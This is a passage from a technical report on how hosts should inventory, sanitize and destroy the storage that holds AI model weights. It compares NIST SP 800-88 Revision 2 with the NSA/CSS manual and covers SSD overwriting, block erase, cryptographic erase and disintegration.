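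The true number of copies could easily be higher than 69. If every server still has the model's files cached in main memory, there are 32 more, for a total of 101. The number also depends on the accelerators. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of HBM between them, enough for one copy. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, so the operator could run two copies on each server, and this wouldn't be visible from outside the machine. The host has to get the number of copies per server from whoever configures the software, which in a commercial region is usually the developer.

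### What a partial copy is worth

Each accelerator in the example holds about 125 gigabytes, an eighth of the model. How useful that eighth is to a thief depends on how the software divides the weights.

Within one server, the software commonly gives each accelerator a slice of every layer (one stage of the model's calculation). If the server has eight accelerators, a thief who takes one cannot run the model, because seven eighths of the numbers in every layer are missing. If the software assigns whole layers instead, the thief gets some complete layers but still no working model. The most worrying case is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. An accelerator may then hold several complete experts along with the parts that all experts share. A skilled thief might get something to run from that, though probably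 much worse than the original.

A thief with only part of a model and enough computing power can also train replacements for the missing weights, and the more of the model the thief has, the less training that should take. Seven eighths of a model is therefore probably worth far more than seven times what one eighth is worth. Even a single share reveals the size of the layers and the numerical precision of the stored weights, which could interest a competitor that doesn't plan to run the stolen model.

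A thief can also assemble the full weights from drives that each hold only a piece. Suppose the host splits the model over eight drives in each server, always in the same order. A thief then needs one drive from each of the eight positions, but the drives can come from any of the 32 servers. If drives fail at random and the thief gets every failed one, a full set takes 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 22 drives on average. With 256 drives and one in a hundred failing each year, that would take more than eight years, longer than the servers are likely to last. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then, and pieces of different versions do not fit together. A fleet a hundred times as large would produce 22 failed drives in about a month. When the host retires a whole server, the eight drives that leave with it already make a full set.

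So a partial copy should have its own line in the inventory and get the same treatment as a full one. Encryption affects a copy's value more than size does, because even a complete encrypted copy is useless without the key. The inventory should also list every place that stores a key, such as the security chip with 128 bytes of memory on Dell's XE8545.

### How inventories fail

Undocumented caches are probably the most common omission. Software that downloads a model often keeps the files in a hidden folder after installing them elsewhere. Some shared file systems keep local copies on each server to speed up the next load. Engineers may also package the weights with the software that runs them, which leaves another copy on the server that distributes the packages. Engineers may not know what their tools do by default, so asking them is not enough. The host can load the model once on a test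 server, watch which devices record new data, and search every connected drive for very large files.

That search can miss data on a solid-state drive. Flash wears out, so the drive's controller keeps spare blocks and moves data off worn blocks without reporting the move to the operating system. The old block may keep its contents even though no file points to it. The spare space can be large. A drive sold as 3.84 terabytes usually contains about 4.4 terabytes of flash. A drive that has ever held weights should therefore stay on the list even when a search finds none.

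Most inventory software reports only what a server contains now, so replaced parts drop out of the record. When a technician swaps a failed drive, the new serial number overwrites the old one, even though the old drive still holds its data. The host should keep the old entry open until it has a record that the drive was sanitized. The same applies to parts that the host keeps instead of returning. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet*, for the early DGX-1 server, offers customers the right to keep replaced components because sensitive data might remain in them. The inventory should include the shelves where these parts are stored.

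Serial numbers are easy to collect while a part works but sometimes impossible to collect after it fails, because a dead drive cannot be queried and its label may be missing. Many hosts record the server's serial number but not those of the boot drives or DPUs inside it. If the host in the example later shreds 32 local drives, the count will match the inventory, but without serial numbers nobody can tell whether someone had swapped one of the original drives for a blank.

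## Choosing between the NIST and NSA/CSS rules

Once the host has listed every part that can retain weights, it has to decide how to sanitize each one. Two American documents set different rules for this. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) often lets an organization wipe a drive and reuse it. The manual from the NSA and its military partner, the Central Security Service (CSS), normally requires the drive to be physically destroyed. Which document applies depends on the system the part came from, so two identical drives holding the same weights may have to be sanitized differently.

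### Which rule applies

The host should first find out whether the part has ever been in a national security system. Under federal law, these include all classified systems, as well as unclassified ones that support intelligence work, military command or weapons. NIST's guidelines don't apply to these systems unless the officials in charge of them approve. The responsible agency's own security rules apply instead, and for classified storage they usually lead to NSA methods.

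For other federal systems, NIST's control catalog requires agencies to sanitize media before disposing of them or releasing them for reuse outside the organization, and SP 800-88 explains how to organize the work. Private companies can follow SP 800-88 voluntarily, so it binds the host of a commercial cloud region only through a contract or the host's obligations to federal customers.

NIST accepts NSA specifications, so a host that destroys an unclassified drive by an NSA method also complies with NIST's rules. However, wiping a classified drive to NIST's standard does not declassify it.

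### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST issued a draft of the current text in July 2025 and withdrew it when the final version, Revision 2, came out on 26 September. The draft is still online and looks much like the final version, but its page headers include "ipd", for initial public draft. The definitions here follow the draft's wording. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, describes the same three methods in its summary of the final text.

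The host clears a device by using ordinary commands to overwrite every location that a user can address. This protects against someone who reads the device through its normal interface, but it may miss a flash drive's spare blocks, which those commands cannot reach.

Purging a device means making its data infeasible to recover, even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, while leaving the device potentially reusable. The host usually does this with a dedicated sanitize command, which reaches areas that ordinary commands miss. Revision 1's definition, still in NIST's online glossary, has the same laboratory standard but omits reuse.

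Destroying a device must prevent a laboratory from recovering its data, and it also leaves the device unable to store data again. The draft warns that just bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave some of the data accessible to a good laboratory.

The draft assumes that a nation-state could have such a laboratory. States are also among the actors most likely to steal frontier weights, so clearing is too weak for a device that holds them in readable form. Purging and destroying are supposed to give the same protection, but purging requires more trust in the manufacturer. The draft acknowledges that users may find it difficult or impossible to know how a drive carries out its sanitize command.

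### NIST's decision flow

The choice among the three methods depends on how sensitive the data are, whether anyone will reuse the device, and whether it will leave the organization's control. In Revision 2, the first question is whether the device will be reused. If not, destroying it may be the simplest and cheapest course, according to the draft. For the rest, the table follows Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure company Blancco that describes the final text.

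| Confidentiality category | Device stays in the organization | Device leaves the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge if possible, otherwise clear | Purge |
| Moderate | Purge if possible; the draft lets the owner accept the risk of clearing | Purge |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

The categories come from FIPS 199, a federal standard that rates the harm a disclosure would do to an organization's operations, its assets, or individuals: low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, and high for severe or catastrophic harm. An agency with routine documents could rate its system moderate, even though the model on the same drives is worth far more to the developer than the documents are to the agency. A developer that wants its model handled as high-category data should require this in its contract.

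Whether a device leaves the organization's control can depend on the type of service contract. Under the draft, a part that the host sends away in a warranty exchange and will not get back is outside the host's control. A part sent for repair can still count as under control if the contract protects the confidentiality of the data. The same failed accelerator board might therefore need sanitizing before a warranty exchange but not before a repair under such a contract.

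This part of the flow is harder to apply in the cloud, because the organization that controls the drive is the cloud provider. A drive that moves from the developer's server to another customer's never leaves the provider's control, but for the developer it has gone to an outside party. When several customers share a drive, the draft lets the provider sanitize only the departing customer's portion if the provider trusts the mechanism. It recommends sanitizing the whole device whenever possible, because data may have spilled outside the expected area. Developers can avoid this problem with shared drives by using dedicated ones.

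The draft also exempts unclassified media from sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and hold no personal information or material marked "For Official Use Only". Read literally, this exemption would cover a drive full of a company's unpublished weights. Elsewhere, the draft allows skipping sanitization only if disclosure would cause no harm or financial loss, which suggests that such a drive should be sanitized. A contract can remove the ambiguity by listing weights as data that must be sanitized.

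After sanitizing the hardware, the host checks that the operation finished properly and decides whether the result protects the data well enough. If not, it tries another technique or a stronger method.

### From Revision 1 to Revision 2

NIST first published the guidelines in 2006 and revised them in December 2014 and September 2025. Revision 1's appendices explained how to sanitize each type of device. According to NIST's announcement, Revision 2 removed these details, except those on cryptographic erase, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. Organizations should now follow IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard they approve themselves. The guidelines focus on running a sanitization program, with a policy, assigned responsibilities and records.

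Under Revision 1, a disposal contractor's claim to follow NIST 800-88 referred to particular techniques. Under Revision 2, the buyer also has to ask which standard the contractor uses. Revision 2 refers readers to IEEE 2883 for techniques, but a host can also approve a standard of its own, and NIST's announcement doesn't specify how strict that standard must be. *Understanding NIST 800-88* (2022), a guide that the disposal company SK Tes has since updated, overstates the change when it says Revision 2 sends readers to IEEE 2883 for all techniques. A developer should name IEEE 2883 or the NSA's methods in the contract.

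Revision 2 also rejects the practice of overwriting hard disks several times, which many contracts still reflect. Companies used to cite a Defense Department document, DoD 5220.22-M, to justify it. The draft mentions schemes of up to 39 passes and says they add very little protection. An organization that wants more assurance than one pass gives should purge or destroy the drive instead. An offer of a "DoD wipe" therefore suggests that the contractor's procedures are old, and it does not reflect what the Pentagon requires for classified drives today.

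### What IEEE 2883 adds

IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines sanitization methods, the techniques that count as each method for each type of storage, and ways to verify the outcome. It calls the third method "destruct". Its working group wrote it partly because some earlier standards contained no mandatory requirements. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, says that claims of compliance are meaningless without "shall" requirements.

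Hosts can find drives designed with IEEE 2883 in mind. According to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026), the base specification for NVMe, the interface most data-center flash drives use, refers to IEEE 2883 for its purge requirements. The Open Compute Project's specification for data-center drives does too. A companion document, IEEE 2883.1, came out in 2025 to help organizations choose a sanitization method.

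Chandramouli and Hibbard, who wrote Revision 2, list some basic questions as still open in their January 2026 slides with Suhler: how clear differs from purge, whether resistance to laboratory techniques should remain the test for purge, and what counts as proof of sanitization. IEEE 2883 is under revision, and its working group is preparing a separate standard for purge and destruct. Contracts should therefore cite a dated edition and cover what happens when a new one appears.

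The standard is also stricter about some physical methods than NIST's older guidance. SNIA, the storage industry's trade association, says the standard does not approve shredding or pulverizing, because even a two-millimeter square of a disk platter can hold a large amount of recoverable data. Shredded drives may therefore fail to meet some of the standards that SP 800-88 accepts.

### What the NSA manual covers

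The 19 February 2026 edition of NSA/CSS Policy Manual 9-12 applies to the agency's own staff, contractors and storage devices. It covers information from unclassified to top secret. The previous edition, from December 2020, had "Destruction" as well as "Sanitization" in its title.

The NSA manual's aim is stricter than NIST's. NSA defines sanitization as removing information so that nobody can recover it with "any known technique or analysis", whereas NIST lets the organization choose the level of effort to defend against. National security definitions are not all this strict. NIST's *sanitization* glossary entry shows that the committee that sets standards for national security systems adopted nearly the same definition as NIST and listed clear and purge, neither of which the NSA manual uses, among the available actions.

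For solid-state drives, the manual allows disintegration and incineration. The disintegrator must be on one of the NSA's Evaluated Products Lists (EPLs), which name destruction equipment that meets the agency's specifications. The lists may also permit other methods. The manual does not include cryptographic erase, so a host cannot use it to release a classified drive, however strong the encryption.

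The manual does not name GPUs or HBM, and it groups RAM and flash together as solid-state storage. Users may sanitize DRAM, and so presumably HBM, by removing the power, but they must disintegrate or incinerate the flash on an accelerator board. The glossary confuses matters by saying that sanitization leaves a device inoperable, which removing the power does not do. For devices it does not cover, the manual refers users to the NSA's Center for Storage Device Sanitization Research. A written answer from the center about a particular accelerator would be more useful than a host's own reading of the glossary.

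### How other classified systems come under NSA methods

Most classified systems that run commercial models belong to other agencies, so the manual does not apply to them directly, but other rules incorporate its methods. The most general is 32 CFR Part 2001, the government-wide directive on classified information. If an NSA EPL covers a method of destruction, the directive requires agencies that destroy classified material by that method to use only equipment on the list, even if the manual does not apply to them.

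Defense Department inspectors use a checklist that cites the department's own manual on protecting classified information (DoDM 5200.01), the federal rules for contractors, SP 800-88 and the NSA manual. The copy in STIG Viewer's *Classified Destruction* (2025) requires a site to have suitable destruction equipment or a plan to get access to it. A site without equipment may take its classified material to the NSA or to another defense organization that has agreed to destroy it.

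Passing this check is modest evidence, because a site can pass by having a plan and keeping its old drives in a safe. The checklist rates a lack of equipment or plans as a medium-severity finding, but it puts failure to lock up obsolete classified media in its most serious category. A drive holding the developer's weights may therefore sit in a safe for a long time and then travel to another site for destruction. The December 2025 checklist still cites the 2020 edition of the NSA manual, so a site should confirm with its security office which edition it has to follow.

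The NSA manual tells government contractors to follow the policy of the government body that oversees their industrial security. For most defense contractors, including a cloud provider that runs a Secret region for the Pentagon, that body is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The contractor that manages Los Alamos, where OpenAI's o3 runs on Venado, is overseen by the Energy Department, which has its own security orders. A cloud provider with several government customers may have to follow a different policy in each region, and should get written confirmation of which one applies before a drive fails.

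### Why commercial weights take on the system's level

A commercial model's weights are unclassified when they arrive, and copying them to a Secret system does not make them classified, since the developer still has an identical file in its own data center. But a server may write users' questions, logs or the contents of its memory to the same drive, and an ordinary search can miss this data. Because it is hard to prove that a drive holds only weights, the facility has to handle the whole device at the system's classification level.

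Copying only the weights back out could still leak classified data, because someone could hide it in them by changing the last bit of each number. In a model with a trillion weights, those bits could carry 125 gigabytes. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that a copy still matches the original exactly, but a developer that already has the original doesn't need the copy.

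The weights themselves can also become classified. If the government customer trains the model further on classified documents, the new weights may contain recoverable traces of those documents. The developer may then have no right to see the new weights, even if it owns the original model and its engineers wrote the training software.

A developer that delivers weights to a classified facility should plan not to get any drive back. Under the NSA's process, the owner of a drive sanitizes it and then decides whether its remains count as unclassified, a step called administrative declassification. At best, the developer could get back debris. This also applies to drives the developer bought, so the contract price should include their cost. The developer can sometimes keep its transfer drive by connecting it only to an unclassified machine, which sends the weights into the classified system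 through a one-way link. The facility has to approve this arrangement before delivery, because nobody can undo a direct connection to the classified system.

The classified rule protects the secrecy of the weights better because it ends with the destruction of every drive, whereas a commercial host might wipe the drive and sell it. But under the classified rule, the developer gives up the hardware and most of its ability to check what happens to it.

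### The two rules compared

| | NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2 | NSA/CSS Policy Manual 9-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Federal systems outside national security; voluntary for companies | NSA/CSS staff and contractors; other classified systems adopt its methods through their own rules |
| Aim | Make recovery infeasible for a chosen level of effort | Prevent recovery by any known technique |
| Reuse | Possible after clear or purge | Not for drives; some volatile memory survives the process |
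| Accepted techniques | IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard the organization approves | The methods listed for each device type, with EPL equipment where the manual requires it |
| Decision-maker | The organization, after weighing the risk | The NSA sets the methods; the device's owner decides on declassification |

### Three choices

The first example is an unclassified server in a commercial cloud region, with eight data drives that hold weights. No federal rule determines which sanitization standard applies, so the developer has to set one in its contract with the cloud provider. A sensible contract puts the weights in the high category and requires the provider to purge each drive by an IEEE 2883 technique before another customer uses it. It also requires the provider to destroy any drive that would otherwise leave its possession, and any failed drive that no longer responds to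 commands, because the provider cannot purge it. If the provider objects to the cost, the developer could accept purging instead of destruction for drives that have only ever held encrypted weights, provided the developer controls the keys.

The same server in a Secret region needs a different plan. The provider asks its oversight agency which rules apply, then destroys the drives by an NSA method when they leave service. It may be able to move a working drive to another Secret server, because the NSA manual covers disposal and recycling, while the system's own security plan governs reuse within the same classification level. The developer should ask the provider to purge the weights first. Purging wouldn't change the drive's classification, but it would keep the weights from spreading to machines the developer doesn't know about.

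Moving a device from an unclassified system to a classified one is simple. The provider can install an unclassified drive in the Secret server once the security office approves, and from then on it is a Secret drive. If the drive holds one developer's weights and will serve another's model, the provider should purge it before the move, while the developer can still get unclassified evidence of the purge. The whole Venado machine moved from unclassified to classified use in 2025, apparently with OpenAI's weights already on it.

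Drives cannot move from a classified system to an unclassified one. A technician who borrows a spare from the unclassified stockroom, tests it in a Secret server for ten minutes and puts it back has created a security incident, even if the server wrote nothing to it. The facility will normally keep the drive and destroy it. Accelerators are a harder case because they have flash memory on the board. An accelerator should stay on the classified side unless the responsible security official has approved a procedure for that exact model.

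### Facilities under another government's rules

A facility abroad follows its own government's rules, even if the model and the hardware are American. In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance on sanitizing storage media. Its goal is to reduce the likelihood of data recovery to an acceptable level, which is closer to NIST's approach than to the NSA's, and it covers both methods that leave media reusable and methods that destroy them. The National Protective Security Authority advises on physical destruction. British and American facilities both use the label "Secret", but a procedure approved by an American official does not automatically satisfy a British one. Before shipping the weights, the developer should find out which authority decides and whether it accepts American certificates or equipment lists.

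## Sanitizing and destroying drives

Drives need the most thorough sanitization because they can keep a complete copy of the weights for years without power. A method that works on one type of drive may have no effect on another. AI servers mostly use solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data as electric charge in flash memory. Large storage systems may also use hard disks, which store data on magnetic platters.

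### Why overwriting misses data on flash

Flash memory cannot overwrite data in place. A chip writes one page at a time but can erase only whole blocks of pages. When a server changes a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page and updates its map of where data is stored. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases the block, which may be much later. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), created 1,000 small files on an SSD, took the drive apart and found up to 16 old copies of some of them.

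Some of those copies come from wear levelling, in which the controller spreads erasures evenly over the blocks and sometimes moves unchanged data. A server that receives a new version of a model every few months may therefore hold pieces of several versions.

The spare capacity of the drives in the 2011 study ranged from 6 to 25 percent of their advertised capacity. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which the user can use only 900. The other 124 gigabytes, which ordinary read commands cannot reach, could hold about an eighth of a one-terabyte model.

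Remapped blocks are a smaller problem but harder to fix. Once the controller has retired a worn block, it stops writing to that block, so overwriting the drive does not erase any data left there.

### Overwriting

A full overwrite sends new data to every address on the drive, which forces the controller to reuse much of the old flash. To find out how much old data survives, Wei and colleagues filled SSDs with a recognizable pattern, sanitized them, took them apart and read the flash chips directly. The pattern included a number for each round of writing, which showed how old any leftover data was. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated a simpler one would cost $200.

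On most of the unencrypted drives, two complete overwrites removed the older data, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of it, roughly 1 percent, after 20 passes. The same fraction of a modern 3.84-terabyte drive would be 38 gigabytes. Overwriting individual files was much less effective, and every technique tested left some of the file behind. Deleting a model directory with a "secure delete" program therefore does not sanitize the drive.

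Compression can also weaken an overwrite. If the controller compresses data, a terabyte of zeros may take up very little flash and leave most of the old data in place. Overwriting with random data avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with retired blocks.

### Block erase

The block erase command tells the controller to erase the drive's flash blocks, including those the user cannot access. It is fast and leaves the drive reusable, but it erases everything only if the firmware (the controller's built-in software) works as the manufacturer promises and every block still responds.

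Wei and colleagues found that drive firmware often lacked a reliable erase command. None of their 12 drives supported the block erase command, which was still in a draft standard. Eight supported an older erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result, and only four of the other seven erased reliably. Two had a bug that could leave all the data in place except at the first address, although they correctly reported the failure. The remaining drive reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open the files.

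That last faulty drive could have passed the check in NIST's July 2025 draft, which lets the host verify an erasure from the tool's completion status, errors and the drive's health. Under the draft, sampling the contents is unnecessary unless the organization requires it. A developer should require it for any drive that held readable weights, because it takes little effort. If 1 percent of the addresses still held old data, reading 300 random addresses would find some of it about 95 percent of the time.

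Sampling a drive through its normal interface can't reach spare or retired blocks. Wei and colleagues concluded that each implementation must be tested individually before it can be trusted. A host with thousands of identical drives can spare one of each model and firmware version to take apart.

### Cryptographic erase

Cryptographic erase destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data on the drive. It suits self-encrypting drives, which use a media encryption key to encrypt everything before writing it to flash or a platter. The user cannot turn this encryption off.

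The drive usually protects the media key with a second key, called the key encryption key or wrapping key. When someone unlocks the drive, it uses the wrapping key to decrypt the media key, and the media key to decrypt the data. This lets the owner change a password without re-encrypting terabytes of data. To erase the drive, the host can sanitize the media key, or it can sanitize the wrapping key so that the media key stays encrypted forever. Both methods meet NIST's definition.

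Both take a fraction of a second, however large the drive is. If the encryption is sound, they also cover old copies, spare blocks and retired blocks, because all of those contain only encrypted data. The table lists NIST's conditions from the draft, along with ways they could fail on an AI server.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The data were encrypted before they reached the drive | An engineer copies the weights first and turns on encryption later |
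| The host knows where the device stores the key and can sanitize that area | Wear levelling leaves an old copy of the key in a spare block |
| The host sanitizes every copy of the key | A backup system still has one |
| The host can sanitize the wrapping keys | Several drives share a wrapping key, and some are still in use |
| The operator can identify and run the right command | A technician runs a quick format instead |

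The draft says not to use this technique to purge a drive if nobody knows whether the drive held sensitive data before encryption began. NIST also requires federal agencies to use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, the government's standard for cryptographic products.

The final text of Revision 2 calls for at least 128 bits of security strength, according to BitRaser. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about ten billion billion years. NIST says the final text also gives guidelines for erasing the keys by zeroization, a standard process for destroying key material inside a cryptographic module.

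An attacker would look for a weakness in the encryption before trying to guess the key. One possible weakness is encrypting too much data with a single key. Chandramouli and colleagues report that most self-encrypting drives use an algorithm called XTS-AES, whose 2025 standard recommends encrypting at most one tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and sets a hard limit of 256 tebibytes. They say these requirements may force changes to most self-encrypting drives. A full 3.84-terabyte drive with one key exceeds the recommended maximum but is far below the hard limit.

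Encrypted data can also become readable later. Connolly notes that Revision 2 warns that advances such as quantum computing could make cryptographic erase insufficient for data that stay sensitive for a long time. This matters less for weights than for a government customer's secrets on the same drive, because weights lose much of their value when better models appear.

### How one backup defeats the erasure

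Suppose a host keeps a one-terabyte model on each of 32 local drives and encrypts the drives with software. Each drive has its own media key, stored in a small header on the drive. The host encrypts all 32 headers with the same 256-bit wrapping key, which it keeps on a key server. Every night, the key server backs itself up to another building.

When the host retires the servers, an administrator deletes the wrapping key from the key server. The log records a successful cryptographic erase, and the host sells the drives. A buyer who examines one finds a terabyte of data that looks random.

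But last night's backup still contains the 32-byte wrapping key. Someone with that backup and one drive can decrypt the header, read the media key and decrypt the entire model. The same wrapping key also opens the other 31 drives. An inspector could examine every drive and find no fault, because the remaining copy of the key is in the backup in the other building.

Overwriting the headers might not have helped, since wear levelling could have left old headers in spare blocks. The host needed to destroy every copy of the wrapping key or run a block erase on the drives. A self-encrypting drive that creates its own media key and never exports it is safer, because once the drive has destroyed that key, a backup of the wrapping key can't be used to recover the data.

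### What Revision 2 allows for external keys

According to NIST's announcement, Revision 2 clarifies when it is "potentially acceptable" to use keys that the organization manages outside the drive. The draft advises against trusting cryptographic erase if someone has backed up the keys or left them with a third party in escrow, unless the organization is highly confident in how and where they were kept. IEEE 2883.1, the companion guide on choosing a method, is stricter according to BitRaser's summary, which says it treats cryptographic erase as insufficient on its own when such copies exist and suggests physical destruction as one alternative.

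Keeping encryption keys outside the drive can also make sanitization easier. A dead drive cannot run an erase command, but if its only keys are on a key server, the host can destroy them there. *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (Suhler, 2024) describes a feature called Key Per I/O that works this way. Each write command can use a different key from an external key manager, and the drive does not retain the keys when it loses power. A host could give one developer's weights their own key on a shared drive and later destroy only that key.

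A developer could run its own key manager and erase its weights remotely. However, the host's servers need the keys while the model runs, so the developer still has to trust that nobody at the host made a copy.

Another approach is to keep a necessary part of the key out of flash. Chandramouli and colleagues mention an Open Compute Project specification, L.O.C.K., that includes sanitization based on fuses, chip elements that can change only once. If the drive needs a value held in fuses to recover its media key, altering the fuses makes any leftover copies of the encrypted key useless.

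### When self-encrypting drives fail

Many self-encrypting drives sold between 2014 and 2018 did not protect their data properly. In *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of several models and could recover all the data on many of them without the password. The models came from three manufacturers that together made roughly 60 percent of the SSDs sold in that period.

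The most serious mistake was that the password did not protect the media key. The drive checked the password before unlocking, but it also stored everything needed to decrypt the data, so someone who altered the firmware could skip the check. Microsoft's BitLocker made this worse because, by default, it turned off its own encryption when a drive advertised built-in encryption.

These attacks targeted locked drives and do not work on a drive that has actually destroyed its media key. They matter most when a drive fails before anyone can erase it, because its built-in encryption is then the only protection for the weights until someone destroys the drive.

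The paper also describes problems that directly affect cryptographic erase. Wear levelling can preserve an old, unprotected copy of the media key. A drive may also save its working memory, including the key, to flash when it goes to sleep. If the drive's random numbers are poor, an attacker may be able to guess the key. Meijer and van Gastel add that compliance tests miss these flaws because they check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands.

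The manufacturers' responses varied. TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs* reports that Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, while Samsung updated its portable T3 and T5 drives but recommended software encryption for its EVO drives. Seagate told CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, that its self-encrypting drives already had certified protections against these threats.

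It is sensible to encrypt weights twice. The developer or host encrypts the files in software before writing them, and the drive encrypts them again. A thief then has to defeat both layers of encryption, provided the software key is not on the same drive.

### What has changed since the older tests

Current interface standards include the dedicated sanitize commands that were missing in 2011. Suhler explains in *Storage Sanitization* that a sanitize operation covers the entire device, including caches, and that nobody can read or write to the drive until the operation succeeds. A failed erasure should therefore be obvious on a drive that follows this design.

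Encryption has also become more common, which reduces what a thief can read but makes erasure harder to test independently. A researcher can test an unencrypted drive by looking for the old data on its chips. Encrypted data look random both before and after the erasure, so the researcher has to find out whether the key survives. The 2011 team could not determine this for one drive.

Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization* reports a newer test, though the company has a product to sell. The paper describes drives whose firmware checks every block after an erasure and displays the result. Cigent anonymously hired several data recovery firms to attack drives that had been through this process. The firms tried advanced techniques, including removing the flash chips, but recovered no user data. This is encouraging, but the paper does not give the number of drives or name the firms. The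 check also relies on the firmware to report its own work accurately, which the faulty drive of 2011 did not do.

The older failure rates are therefore a poor estimate for current data-center drives. They are still a good reason to test the exact drive model, because one manufacturer's working firmware is weak evidence that another's will work.

### What the NSA requires in 2026

The NSA's February 2026 manual lists the following methods. For each type of drive, it also accepts any other method in the relevant Evaluated Products List (EPL).

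| Drive | Methods |
|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Disintegrate in an EPL machine approved for the device, or incinerate above 500 °C |
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss with an EPL degausser and then deform the platters; disintegrate in an EPL machine; or incinerate above 670 °C |
| Hybrid drive, with platters and flash | Disintegrate in an EPL machine approved for hard disks; separate the circuit board and treat each part by its own rule; or incinerate above 670 °C |
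| Heat-assisted recording disk | Incinerate above 670 °C |

Degaussing exposes a disk to a magnetic field strong enough to remove the recorded pattern. It has no useful effect on flash, which stores data as electric charge, so a degaussed SSD may be broken and still contain all its data. The degausser has to be strong enough for the particular disk. The NSA requires a test before each session because the machines can weaken. A hard knock or a temperature above 49 °C can permanently damage a degausser that uses permanent magnets.

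The NSA requires staff to deform the platters after degaussing. They may use any method, including any hard drive shredder. NIST has also become more skeptical of degaussing. Connolly quotes the final Revision 2 as stating that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique".

Hard disks that use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) are harder to degauss because their magnetic material strongly resists change when cool. To write data, a laser briefly heats each spot on the disk. The manual warns that any hard disk made after 2020 may use HAMR. Staff can recognize HAMR disks sold in the United States by a laser safety statement on the label that mentions Laser Notice No. 56.

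The manual is inconsistent about heat-assisted disks. Incineration is the only approved method in one passage, but the detailed instructions also allow other methods listed in the EPLs. The NSA updates these lists every quarter, so a site that wants to use a machine should find it in the current list, check that the entry covers these disks and keep a copy with its records.

When a furnace set to 500 °C incinerates a full load of drives, the ones in the middle reach that temperature last. The manual sets a temperature but no duration, so a useful record would show the temperature of the load itself and how long it stayed there. The heat destroys the data by driving the charge out of the memory cells. Silicon melts only at about 1,400 °C, so intact chips in the ash do not prove that the process failed.

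### How much a fragment can hold

A disintegrator cuts a drive repeatedly until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen. The NSA manual sets no particle size for solid-state drives and defers to the EPL. Sellers of listed machines usually advertise a particle size of 2 millimeters, which is also the size the manual gives for magnetic tape. A site should confirm the figure in the current list, because a machine approved for hard disks may leave pieces that are too large for flash.

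Even a 2-by-2-millimeter piece of a flash chip could hold 80 gigabits, or 10 gigabytes, if the chip stores 20 gigabits per square millimeter. SK hynix reported about that density in 2023 for a chip with more than 300 layers of memory cells. At one byte per parameter, 10 gigabytes is ten billion parameters, or 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model. A drive with 4.4 terabytes of flash would produce about 440 such pieces.

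The amount of data a piece can hold grows with the square of its edge length. A 1-millimeter piece would hold 2.5 gigabytes, and a 4-millimeter piece would hold 40. Manufacturers also stack several chips in one package, so a 2-millimeter piece of a 16-chip stack could hold 160 gigabytes if its layers stayed together.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that every memory cell survives. Cutting cracks the silicon and severs the wiring that selects and reads the cells, so the $1,000 reader from the 2011 study could not read a cut piece. A laboratory would have to reach the cells through hundreds of layers and measure tiny differences in charge without disturbing them.

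A laboratory that read data from the fragments would then have to reassemble it. Controllers usually scramble data before writing it and spread each file over many chips, so neighboring parameters may be in different pieces. Mixing the debris makes those pieces even harder to match, and the NSA tells staff to sanitize devices in bulk when feasible and to mix what remains. If the weights were encrypted and the key is gone, even a perfect reading of every cell would yield only random-looking data.

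A thief is therefore very unlikely to recover a model from a 2-millimeter fragment. Coarse shredders are more worrying because many commercial machines cut drives into pieces a few centimeters long. A flash package is often less than 2 centimeters on its longest side, so it can come through undamaged. A package that stacks 16 one-terabit chips holds two terabytes, and a thief could remove it from the debris and read it with modest equipment. It would probably contain only a share of each file, but several surviving packages could be enough to rebuild much of an unencrypted model.

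### Destroying or reusing drives

Consistent with this calculation, NIST's Revision 2 advises against shredding and pulverizing for anything above the lowest security categories, because data density keeps rising and harder materials make some machines less effective. This advice doesn't conflict with the NSA's use of disintegrators, which produce much smaller pieces, but it should worry anyone whose contract only requires a contractor to "shred" the drives.

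One argument for verified erasure is that it creates less waste than destruction. Chandramouli and colleagues call destruction the most certain method, but say that it is expensive and creates waste, and that many organizations now find it less acceptable. NIST's draft says purging may be more appropriate than destruction when an organization considers the environment, the cost of the drive or the difficulty of destroying it.

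Cigent also asks the NSA to accept its block-by-block check in place of destruction for classified drives. It argues that destruction takes time and equipment that people in the field may not have, so they may do nothing. This argument is strong for a military unit leaving a country in a hurry, but much weaker for a data center that can lock a drive in a safe until a disintegrator is available.

Cigent also relies too heavily on NIST when it argues that NIST does not require destruction, even for the most sensitive data, if the host purges the drive and checks the result. This is true only while the drive stays inside the organization. NIST recommends destroying such a drive when it leaves. Cigent itself advises purging, verifying and then destroying a drive at the end of its life, although it says elsewhere that its product removes the need for destruction. The 2026 manual, published after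 Cigent's paper, does not include the proposed method.

Reusing drives also creates opportunities for mistakes. In a 2026 survey by the erasure company Blancco, which Connolly cites, more than 30 percent of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed devices that still held data. Blancco profits from concern about such leaks, but it is plausible that reuse causes them. A host that reuses thousands of drives has to erase every one correctly, whereas destroying them mainly requires making sure that none go missing.

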